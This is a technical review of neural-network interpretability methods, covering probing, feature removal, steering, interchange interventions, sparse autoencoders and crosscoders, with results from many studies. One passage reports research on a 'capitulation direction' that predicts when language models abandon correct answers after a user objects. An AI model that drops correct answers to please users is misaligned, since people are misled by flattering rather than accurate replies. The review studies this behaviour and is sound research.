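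Plots have the same problem, because they usually show only two components. In a plot of one trained network, the examples form two clear clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and both clusters mix examples with different values of the hard feature. In other networks with one easy feature, the hard feature was visible along the third component. Each additional easy feature moved it one component later, so with four it was visible only along the sixth. t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, showed the hard feature more clearly when there was one easy feature, but its plots also became difficult to read with four. Someone who saw only these plots could conclude that the network had learned a much simpler task than it had.

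A feature's share of the variance also affects what other models learn from the representation. The researchers froze the trained networks and trained new classifiers on their activations, using a new label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were weakly predictive, the classifiers relied on them about equally. As both became more predictive, the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy one. This agrees with the earlier finding that probes on a language model rely more on the features that move its activations furthest.

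Predictivity may have mattered because it affects how often the two features disagree. If each feature independently matches the label 60 per cent of the time, they disagree on 48 per cent of examples. If each matches it 95 per cent of the time, they disagree on only 9.5 per cent, so the classifier has few examples that show it needs both.

### Computing with encrypted numbers

In a 2025 perspective article, Lampinen and colleagues argue that these results are a problem for any method that treats variance as a sign of importance, including principal component analysis, many regressions and many comparisons between networks and brains. They warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers concentrate on features that produce strong signals and overlook others that also affect behaviour.

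Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which lets us calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a toy version, we encrypt a digit by adding a secret random digit, called a key, and keeping only the last digit of the sum. With keys 9 and 5, the digits 3 and 4 become 2 and 9. Someone who doesn't know the keys can add the encrypted digits and get 1 (the last digit of 11). To decrypt the sum, we subtract both keys, 1 − 9 − 5 = −13, and add 20 to get a digit between 0 and 9. The result is 7, which is 3 + 4.

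If we choose new keys at random each time, every encrypted digit is equally likely whatever the original was. In a layer that contained only encrypted digits, the original digits would explain none of the variance and no probe could decode them without the keys, yet the addition would still be correct. The toy version can only add, but Craig Gentry showed in 2009 that an encryption scheme can allow unrestricted computation. With such a scheme, as *FHEON* (2025) describes, a user can send encrypted data to a neural network on a remote server and decrypt the answer it returns.

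This proves that a system can compute with a feature that ordinary analyses of its activations cannot detect, but it is not evidence that networks learn to do so by themselves. Encrypted computation is slow, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such practical limits may favor simpler representations in both brains and artificial networks. The parity experiment is more relevant to ordinary networks, because its hard feature was easy to decode and only had a small share of the variance.

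One could object that "bias" is the wrong word for these unequal shares, since they come from real differences between the features and affect what the network learns later. Lampinen and colleagues are somewhat sympathetic to this view, but their main concern is the conclusions researchers draw, which can be wrong whatever the cause is called. Researchers have good reason to investigate a feature that explains a large share of the variance, but little reason to ignore one just because its share is small.

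Giving every direction equal weight wouldn't solve the problem. The network in the main experiment has two outputs, so at most two of the 64 dimensions in its last hidden layer can affect its answers, and each of the rest would count as much as either of those two. Intervening on the activations is a stronger test, but researchers usually choose where to intervene by looking for strong signals. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, so that it's obvious when the features found so far can't account for all of it. That is easy for a network with two outputs but much harder for a language model.

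### Does variance indicate importance in larger models?

Language models can have even more uneven variance, partly for a different reason. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. In the models' middle layers, a single direction held 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance. The cause was a few extremely large activations, which can be mostly independent of the input.

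Delisle and Tan studied how this affects sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions and rebuild each list of activations from a small number of them. Researchers often judge a dictionary by the share of variance it explains. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the dictionary explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Only about 0.11 per cent of the total variance lay outside that direction, so missing a third of it lowered the overall score by 0.04 percentage points. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the dictionary and added it back afterwards, the error outside that direction fell by about a third.

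Deleting low-variance directions can also make a model's predictions much worse. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) kept only the highest-variance principal components of the activations in GPT-2's middle blocks and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between.

| Directions kept | Variance kept (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 | 100 | 47 |
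| 256 | About 99.9 | 145 |
| 64 | About 99 | 524 |
| 8 | About 95 | 3,441 |

GPT-2 is small and old, and it is one of the models in which Delisle and Tan found a dominant direction, which accounts for 97 per cent of the variance. Keeping 95 per cent of the variance may therefore preserve little besides that direction. The experiment shows that low-variance directions are collectively essential to GPT-2, but it doesn't show that high-variance ones are unimportant. Delisle and Tan cite evidence that removing the weights that produce the massive activations can severely damage a language model.

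In an ordinary image classifier, simple features tend to influence decisions more than complex ones. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) extracted 10,000 features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and counted a feature as simple if linear probes could decode it from early layers. The simple features tended to have more influence, and the network learned them earlier. Lampinen and colleagues made their features equally important by design, so their results can't show how often variance and importance coincide in practice. But the method Fel and colleagues used finds features by reconstructing the activations, so it is more likely to miss those with little variance.

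The size of a feature's representation seems more informative when features compete. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on colour words printed in a different colour, such as "RED" in blue ink. CLIP chose the correct caption 97.8 per cent of the time when the captions named the word, but only 20 per cent when they named the ink. In its representation, the vectors for words had an average length of 6.36, compared with 2.99 for ink colours, and the ink vectors were harder to tell apart. When scrambled letters replaced the words, about 78 per cent of CLIP's answers matched the ink, so it could often identify the colour when no real word competed with it. However, CLIP may not have learned the two features equally well, and the difference in length may not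 be why it followed the word.

When one feature dominates a representation, the model may also generalise poorly in ways that ordinary tests miss. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on invented facts about people in two artificial languages. The models recalled facts with more than 99 per cent accuracy in the language they had learned them in, but with 40 to 100 per cent accuracy in the other. The person and the type of fact, such as place of birth, determined each answer, so the models didn't need to know the language. But when some answers were more common in one language, knowing the language helped the models guess early in training. In those models, language quickly came to explain more of the variance in their representations, and they were worse at recalling facts across languages. The experiments changed the training data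 and not the variance directly, so the larger share may have been a symptom of the separation between languages rather than its cause.

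## Does the network use a feature that can be decoded from it?

A network can carry information about a feature that its task gave it no reason to learn. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some of these networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in these pairs, so it couldn't help the networks tell the classes apart. They then probed the networks for tense, using sentences in both tenses. In one design, the probe was 82.8 per cent accurate, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The figure was 82.9 per cent for a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

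Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text. With random initial vectors, the two accuracies fell to 63.1 and 63.8 per cent but were still almost equal. In an artificial task, a network had to classify whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random, so it had nothing to do with the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance, though less accurately in networks with fewer units.

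Explained variance can't show whether a network uses a feature either, because researchers calculate it without looking at the network's output. To find out, they have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

### Removing a feature

One approach is to remove everything that a linear probe could use. Suppose a probe for a two-valued feature has weights *w*, so its score for the activations *h* depends on *w* · *h*. We can remove the part of *h* that lies along *w*:

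*h*′ = (*I* − *ww*ᵀ/‖*w*‖²)*h*

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. If *w* = (1, 2) and *h* = (3, 1), then *w* · *h* = 5 and ‖*w*‖² = 5, so we subtract (1, 2) and are left with (2, −1). The probe's weighted sum is now 2 − 2 = 0. It is zero for every other input too, so this probe can only guess.

A new probe may still decode the feature from another direction, so we train a second probe on the new activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common value. This method is called iterative null-space projection (INLP), where a probe's null space is the set of vectors for which its score is zero. We then run the rest of the network on the remaining activations. Removing any large part of a representation can do damage, so we compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of random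 directions.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this to the last layer of BERT, which represents each word as 768 numbers, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the experiment below, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy was 94 per cent before any removal.

| Feature | Most common value (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the feature (%) | Word accuracy without random directions (%) |
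|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Removing part-of-speech information hurt it much more than removing random directions did, especially for words such as "and" and "of". In a version of the experiment where BERT had to guess hidden words, its accuracy on determiners fell from 82 to 17 per cent, while its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34 per cent.

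Elazar and colleagues report almost no rank correlation (about 0.09) between a probe's accuracy and a feature's importance to BERT. In the same data, the correlation is 0.77 if we first subtract the accuracy of always guessing the most common value from each probe's accuracy. Neither correlation is strong evidence, because there are only six features, and those with many possible values also had the most directions removed. The phrase boundary result is better evidence that a network can ignore a feature we can decode, at least from that layer onwards. BERT may already have used the boundaries in earlier layers, and when the words were hidden, removing them from some middle layers did lower its accuracy.

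### Removing too much or too little

Removing a feature may also damage other features that correlate with it. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by giving BERT the correct labels back and retraining its final step. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy recovered fully, to 97 per cent. For grammatical relations, it reached only 74 per cent, so the removal had taken other information too, which isn't surprising because it had left only 30 of the 768 dimensions.

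In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments. With INLP, random removal this time did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three features, so those results were not evidence that the network uses them. They then tried two more precise methods. For each class, mean projection removes one direction, the difference between that class's average and the average of all the others. LEACE is designed to remove all linear information about a feature while changing the activations as little as possible.

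Using mean projection to remove information about the 45 parts of speech reduced BERT's accuracy from 94 to 65 per cent, and using LEACE reduced it to 71 per cent. Removing 45 random directions made almost no difference. BERT therefore seems to use part of speech, but the drop was only about a third as large as the original experiment had suggested. Even a precise method can't separate two features that always occur together, as when every triangle is red.

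Removal can also leave part of the feature behind. INLP removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may rebuild the feature from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compares the leading methods and reports that all of them trade completeness (removing the whole feature) against selectivity (leaving everything else alone).

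If removing a feature's directions has no effect, the network may therefore still use them. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could decode the nesting depth, but removing the directions the probes relied on had almost no effect. Accuracy depended much more on attention, the mechanism by which one position in a sequence takes in information from another. When the researchers stopped closing brackets from attending to the bracket they had to match, accuracy fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 when they blocked a random connection. But when they intervened on the values that determine where the network attends, they found that the directions they had removed earlier help to guide its attention.

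### Changing a feature's value

Researchers can also change a feature's value, rather than remove the feature, and check whether the network's answer changes to match. This is a stricter test, because general damage is unlikely to produce one particular new answer every time. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* also reports that such edits are more complete and reliable than removal.

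In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction *d* to the activations:

*h*′ = *h* + *αd*

A common choice for *d* is the average activation when the feature is present minus the average when it is absent. Lampinen and colleagues used this choice in one of their 2024 networks, which had separate outputs for an easy feature and a hard one. A large enough push along the easy feature's direction reversed that feature's output for every input, without changing the hard feature's output for any. Pushing along the hard feature's direction reversed only the hard feature's output, unless the push was extremely large.

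The hard feature explained much less of the variance, so the activations for its two values were closer together and it needed the smaller push. Its small share of the variance therefore does not show that the network used it less.

An interchange intervention uses activations that the network produced itself. The researcher runs the network on a source input and a donor input, replaces part of the source's activations with the donor's, and lets the computation continue. If the replaced part carries a feature the network uses, the answer should change to the correct answer for the source input with the donor's value of that feature.

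Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used this method on transformers trained to find one digit of a number *N* written in base *B*. The digit's position is *D*, counting from 0 on the right, and the answer is

⌊*N*/*B*^*D*⌋ mod *B*

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod *B*" means the remainder after dividing by *B*. The networks were 99.8 per cent accurate on new combinations of *N* and *B*. Linear probes at the position where the network reads *D* could predict *B*^*D* with an *R*² of 1.00 and *N*/*B*^*D* with an *R*² of 0.96. It looked as if the network worked through the formula step by step and passed the result on to the positions that write the answer.

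If the answer positions used the quotient from the *D* position, replacing what they receive from that position should change the answer whenever the donor has a different *N*. For example, when *N* = 255, *B* = 16 and *D* = 0, the answer is 15, and a donor with *N* = 100 should shift it towards 4. But when the donor differed only in *N* or only in *B*, the answer never changed. When it differed only in *D*, the answer changed to the donor's 99.8 per cent of the time. The answer positions therefore used this route to determine which digit to report, and did not use the quotient that the probes had found there.

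### Effects that the edit itself creates

Edited activations may be unlike any that the network would produce naturally, so a changed answer may only show that the edit disrupted the network. Darade and Thorat first blocked the same route entirely, then switched to interchange partly for this reason. Interchange reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because a mixture of activations from two inputs may also never occur naturally.

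Researchers can measure the disruption directly, as the change in a model's predictions on unrelated sentences. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered three language models and compared directions at strengths that caused equal disruption. In one experiment, they steered the models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. On questions where a model had given a wrong answer that it seldom repeated when asked again, this raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 18 to 44 percentage points. A random direction that caused the same disruption raised it by 1 to 9 points. Most of the change therefore depended on the direction, though steering in almost any direction would have changed some of these answers.

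A more subtle problem is that an edit can act through a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 for red and −1 for blue, but later layers ignore it. The second would affect the answer if it changed, but it is 0 for every input. A probe can decode colour from this layer, but the network doesn't use it. Now take a red source, (1, 0), and a blue donor, (−1, 0), and swap only their components along the diagonal direction (1, 1). These components are (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), so the result is

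(1, 0) − (0.5, 0.5) + (−0.5, −0.5) = (0, −1)

The second unit is now −1, a value it never normally takes, and the answer may change as though the network had been using colour.

We can detect this by swapping in the whole layer from a donor that differs only in colour. The layer becomes (−1, 0), and the answer stays the same. If swapping one direction changes the answer but swapping the whole layer doesn't, the layer doesn't normally pass the feature on. A real network may also spread a feature it does use over units that later layers ignore, so an ignored part of the direction isn't by itself a sign of this problem. The problem arises when the swap pushes another unit outside its normal range.

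### Probe accuracy and causal effect in recent models

Steering along a probe's weights can also fail when the network does use the feature. Suppose a layer has two units with activations *f* + *n* and *n*, where *f* is the feature and *n* is unrelated variation. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first, which leaves *f*, so its direction is (1, −1). But changing the feature changes only the first unit, in the direction (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction also changes the second unit, which doesn't depend on the feature.

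Sadeghi and Becker tested directions ranging from one that corrects for such variation to the difference between class averages. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best directions for probing had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference between averages had 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked better along directions closer to the difference between averages in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe's direction had only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of steering along the difference between averages, but for sentiment the two were about equally effective. Weak steering along a probe's direction is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores the feature.

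Whether steering works also depends on the layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained probes that were more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering in the early layers had no effect on the next word. Applying the model's own output step to a middle layer's activations and checking whether the right word came out predicted the effect of steering better than probe accuracy did. Across 24 concepts, the highest score on this test had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the steering effect in five models. Some of that correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero on both measures, and without them it was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models.

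In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B into the directions found by a sparse autoencoder. They ranked the directions twice, by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to each. Only 2 of the top 16 directions appeared in both rankings. Removing directions that ranked highly in both changed 13 to 27 per cent of the model's answers, compared with 6 per cent for directions that mattered mainly to the probe and 1 per cent for random ones.

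This comparison favours the shared directions, because the researchers selected them partly for their influence on the answer. When they chose the directions on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2 against 8.5 per cent. Removing the shared directions also did not make the model more truthful. In one test, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", so the directions seem to control a tendency to say "True".

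Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, reach a more favourable conclusion about probes. They looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will abandon a correct answer when a user objects. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the direction had an AUROC of 0.778, removing it lowered the rate of such reversals by 4.8 percentage points, or about a quarter. In two other models, where the direction was less accurate, removing it had no clear effect. They conclude that a probe's quality predicts its causal relevance, but three models are too few to establish that. In one of the two models with no clear effect, the estimated change was −2.1 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −5.9 to +2.1, so the effect could still be as large as in Qwen2.5-7B.

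How closely probe accuracy tracks the benefit of steering also varies between models. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compares the layers of speech models and reports a rank correlation between the two of 0.004 for speakers' sex or gender in Whisper, but 0.64 for their age in HuBERT. Probes can help researchers decide where to intervene, but researchers still need to intervene to test whether the network uses the feature.

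Networks can also use information that linear probes hardly detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in the middle layers of vision transformers that count objects, the activations at the objects' positions affected the answer, although probes could decode the count from them only weakly. In the final layer, probes could easily decode the count from the activations at those positions, but these activations no longer affected the answer. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a transformer with a nonlinear output step to do modular division. The transformer got about 95 per cent of the answers right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20 per cent.

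### What an intervention explains

A probe's accuracy would stay the same if we deleted every layer after the one it reads, so the accuracy can't explain why the network gave a particular answer. A well-controlled intervention can partly explain the answer. For example, we can say that the network Lampinen and colleagues steered gave an input a certain label because part of a layer had one value, and that the label would have been different with another value.

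That still doesn't tell us how the later layers turn the value into an answer. Darade and Thorat found that the network mostly carries the number, the base and the digit's position separately and combines them late, but they didn't establish what it then calculates from them. An effect can also be real but explain only part of the behaviour. Qwen2.5-7B still made about three-quarters of its reversals without the direction that predicted them. And even when changing a feature changes the network's output, the network may rely more on another feature. Checking this requires the conflict tests described earlier.

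## Can features be found and followed through training without naming them first?

Lampinen and colleagues could compare an easy feature with a hard one because they had built both into their data. Probing similarly requires someone to name a feature and label examples of it first. But a language model may well use properties of text that nobody has thought to label. Researchers therefore also work in the opposite order, learning a dictionary of directions from the activations and then trying to work out which property of the input goes with each direction.

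### Learning a dictionary of directions

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, the method that Delisle and Tan tested on language models. Its encoder turns the activations *h* into a longer list of numbers *f*, and its decoder turns *f* back into an estimate of *h*:

*f* = max(0, *W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

*ĥ* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Researchers call each number *fᵢ* a latent, and *dᵢ* is the direction that goes with it. There are usually several times as many latents as units, so countless combinations of latents could rebuild the same activations. Training favours combinations in which few latents are active, by minimising the average of

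loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *fᵢ*‖*dᵢ*‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by *λ*. The penalty includes the length of *dᵢ* because training could otherwise reduce it by shrinking every latent and lengthening every direction, without making the latents sparser. Another version has no penalty and keeps only the *k* largest latents for each input.

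To interpret a latent, researchers run a lot of text through the model, collect the passages where the latent is most active and describe what they have in common. Another language model often writes this description. A latent's activation is a function of the input, so it counts as a feature in this report's sense even before anyone has described it.

A latent's automatic description is a guess and can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Some features don't correspond to a single direction. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which a dictionary of separate directions can represent only in pieces.

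### Three features in two dimensions

A dictionary needs more directions than the layer has units because the network may represent more features than it has units. This is called superposition. Suppose a layer with two units represents three features, with strengths *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃ between 0 and 1, along three directions 120 degrees apart:

*d*₁ = (1, 0)

*d*₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)

*d*₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

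The activations are *h* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃. A simple way to read a feature is to take the dot product of *h* with the feature's direction and set negative results to zero.

| Features present at full strength | Activations | Dot products with *d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃ |
|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 |
| First and second | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

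The reading is exact when one feature is present. When two are present, each appears at half its true strength, and when three are present, the layer looks the same as when none are. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks that learn such arrangements. When features were common, the networks gave the two most important ones a dimension each and left out the rest. When features were rarer, the networks represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls such cases partial superposition, because the network represents more features than it has dimensions but still leaves some out. In full superposition, it represents them all. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*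 (2026), common and important features tend to get directions with less interference, while packing rare or unimportant ones together adds less error.

### Why new combinations cause errors

Every feature in this layer has a direction, but a linear probe may not be able to read it. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when features occur in combinations that were missing from the training data.

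Suppose the first feature sometimes occurs with the second, and the second with the third, but the first and third never occur together in training. We want a probe to tell whether *z*₁ is above 0.5. If the two activations are *x* and *y*, the probe can compute

*x* + *y*/√3 = *z*₁ − *z*₃

In training, *z*₁ and *z*₃ are never both above zero, so subtracting *z*₃ never changes the answer and the probe is always right. On a new input with *z*₁ = 0.9 and *z*₃ = 0.6, the probe gets 0.3 and wrongly answers no. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it misses three-quarters of the new inputs where *z*₁ is above 0.5.

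The features can still be recovered from the activations. Every point in the plane lies between two of the three directions, so only one combination of positive amounts of at most two features produces it. Sparse coding searches for that combination separately for each input. A sparse autoencoder is faster because it uses the same encoder weights for every input, but each latent then depends on a single weighted sum, as the probe's output does. A latent that had learned the sum above would be wrong in the same cases.

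Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data with between 50 and 10,000 features. When sparse coding was given the true feature directions, its codes gave about 97 per cent accuracy on new combinations, regardless of the number of features. When it also had to learn the directions, it scored 92 per cent with up to 500 features, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe on the activations. With many more features, it learned poor directions and did worse than the probe. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the probe for any number of features.

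Barin-Pacela and colleagues have given two explanations for the autoencoders' failure. In the abstract for the conference proceedings, they blame the encoder and report that sparse coding does substantially better even with an autoencoder's dictionary. In the updated full text, they report that replacing the encoder with sparse coding makes no meaningful difference, because the dictionary's directions are badly wrong. The second explanation is better supported, because the full text describes the experiments that separate the two causes.

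The problem could be serious in language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that, for a million features with 100 present at a time, sparse coding needs about 920 dimensions and a linear method about 20,000. By these estimates, a typical transformer layer, with 4,096 dimensions, has enough for sparse coding but not for a linear method. The estimates are very rough because they leave out unknown constant factors. The failure on new combinations has been shown only on artificial data, since no public benchmark of natural text holds back known combinations of concepts for testing.

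### Prediction and discovery

If latents correspond to meaningful concepts, a classifier built from a few of them might need less data than a probe on the raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page. They used the activations of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them.

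The researchers compared the autoencoder classifiers with five methods that used the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They chose the best method for each task on validation data, once with the autoencoder classifiers among the options and once without, and compared the two choices on test data. Reporting each side's best test score instead would have favoured the side with more attempts.

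With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder classifier was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these classifiers slightly lowered the average test score. These classifiers didn't help on average when there were as few as two training examples or when one class was rare. Compared directly with logistic regression, they did worse with mislabelled training examples and often generalised worse to unusual inputs. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French.

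An earlier study found a small advantage for autoencoders, and Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that weak baselines may explain it. In their own tests, autoencoder classifiers beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of datasets when both used only the last token. They won on 19.6 per cent when only the autoencoder classifiers could use the whole text, and on 8.7 per cent when the baselines could use it too, through a probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

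These results concern prediction, where someone has already chosen the feature. A dictionary could still help people discover features that nobody was looking for. For example, one latent distinguished human text from ChatGPT text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on punctuation. This led the researchers to notice that the ChatGPT texts in the dataset more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Another latent led them to grammatical errors in sentences labelled as correct in a well-known dataset.

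In both cases, the researchers later found that they could have learned the same thing by reading the text that a logistic regression scored highest. So these discoveries don't show that a dictionary is necessary. However, both methods started from a dataset with labelled classes, so the researchers knew where to look. The comparison is less informative about exploring a model without labels. A single classifier also gives only one direction per task, while a dictionary can separate several features that contribute to it.

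### What the reconstruction error leaves out

A dictionary doesn't depend on a researcher's list of features, but its loss function has preferences of its own. Suppose a feature is present in a fraction *p* of inputs, moves the activations a distance *s* when present, and doesn't interfere with other features. If no latent represents it, it adds *ps*² to the average squared error. If a latent reproduces a distance *a* of the movement, the average cost is

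*p*[(*s* − *a*)² + *λa*]

The cost is lowest at *a* = *s* − *λ*/2, provided this is positive. Substituting it gives

saving from having the latent = *p*(*s* − *λ*/2)²

With *λ* = 0.5, giving a latent to a feature that moves the activations by 3 in half of the inputs lowers the average loss by about 3.8. For a feature that moves them by 1 in only 1 per cent of inputs, the reduction is about 0.006, over 600 times smaller. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, training favours the first. A feature that moves the activations by less than *λ*/2 gets no latent, even if there is room.

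This formula doesn't depend on the network's output, so a property's absence from a dictionary is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

### Complexity and timing in an image network

Despite that limitation, a dictionary can show how a large number of unnamed features develop. Fel and colleagues studied 10,000 features from the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50. To find them, they learned a dictionary with about five times as many directions as the layer has units, and matched each image's activations as closely as possible by adding together non-negative amounts of these directions.

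They scored each feature's complexity as

*K* = 1 − average over layers of the information a linear probe can use to predict the feature

A feature that becomes decodable only near the end therefore has a high *K*. Simple features included sky, grass and watermarks. The most complex included whiskers and insect legs, thin structures that a network has to trace across an image.

To measure when the network learned each feature, Fel and colleagues tested how well linear probes could decode the final features from the last hidden layer at each of the 90 epochs (passes through the training data). More complex features tended to appear later, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between complexity and lateness. The complexity and timing scores both depend on linear probes, so some of the correlation may come from features that are easy to decode almost anywhere. The timing score covers only features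 present at the end of training, so it misses any that the network learned and then lost.

They measured a feature's importance as the average size of its contribution to a class score, which they could calculate exactly because only a weighted sum follows this layer. The tendency for simple features to be more important was absent after one epoch and developed later in training. The average complexity of the most important 1 per cent of features fell during training, which the researchers compare to sedimentation, with important features settling into earlier layers.

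This may mean that individual features became simpler, or that simple features replaced complex ones in the top 1 per cent without any feature changing. Fel and colleagues learned a new dictionary at each epoch for this measurement, so the top 1 per cent at epoch 80 may not be the same features as at epoch 10. To tell which happened, we need to follow the same feature across checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training).

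### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Several studies train a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, use autoencoders to find out when concepts appear in language models of different sizes. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) describes how to pair latents from consecutive checkpoints so that their activations on the same text correlate as strongly as possible. Pairing can fail even when the model hasn't changed, because autoencoders with different random starting weights learn partly different features.

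A crosscoder avoids pairing by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints. If *h*ᵗ is the list of activations at checkpoint *t*, then

*f* = *σ*(Σₜ *W*ₑᵗ*h*ᵗ + *b*ₑ)

*ĥ*ᵗ = *b*ᵗ + Σᵢ *fᵢdᵢ*ᵗ

loss = Σₜ ‖*h*ᵗ − *ĥ*ᵗ‖² + *λ* Σₜ Σᵢ *fᵢ*‖*dᵢ*ᵗ‖

where *σ* sets weak or negative values to zero. The checkpoints share each latent's activation, but every checkpoint has its own direction for it. If the model hasn't yet learned a feature at some checkpoint, a long direction there would add to both the error and the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. The length of *dᵢ*ᵗ therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at checkpoint *t*.

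Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia language models trained for 143,000 steps. A crosscoder gives each latent a direction at every checkpoint. To check what the length of a direction means, the researchers trained linear probes on one checkpoint at a time to detect when each latent was active. Longer directions went with lower probe error (average correlation −0.87), so length is a good indicator of how well a linear probe can detect a feature, though this doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

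Some features existed in the untrained network and gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training. A feature's direction before that point was also nearly perpendicular to its direction afterwards. Before then, the models had mostly learned how common each word and pair of neighbouring words is.

More complex features tended to peak later, but the relation was weak. Another language model rated 100 features for complexity, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of the peak, which accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation. Specific types of feature appeared in a clearer order. Features that depend on the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while those that recognise a repeated sequence, and so help the model continue it, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

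Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, asked when each feature affects the model's answers. They fitted crosscoders to three checkpoints at a time and estimated how much setting a latent to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb form, as in "the keys are" rather than "the keys is". They then divided the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the total for all three. These are some of the results for Pythia-1B:

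| What the latent detects | After 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
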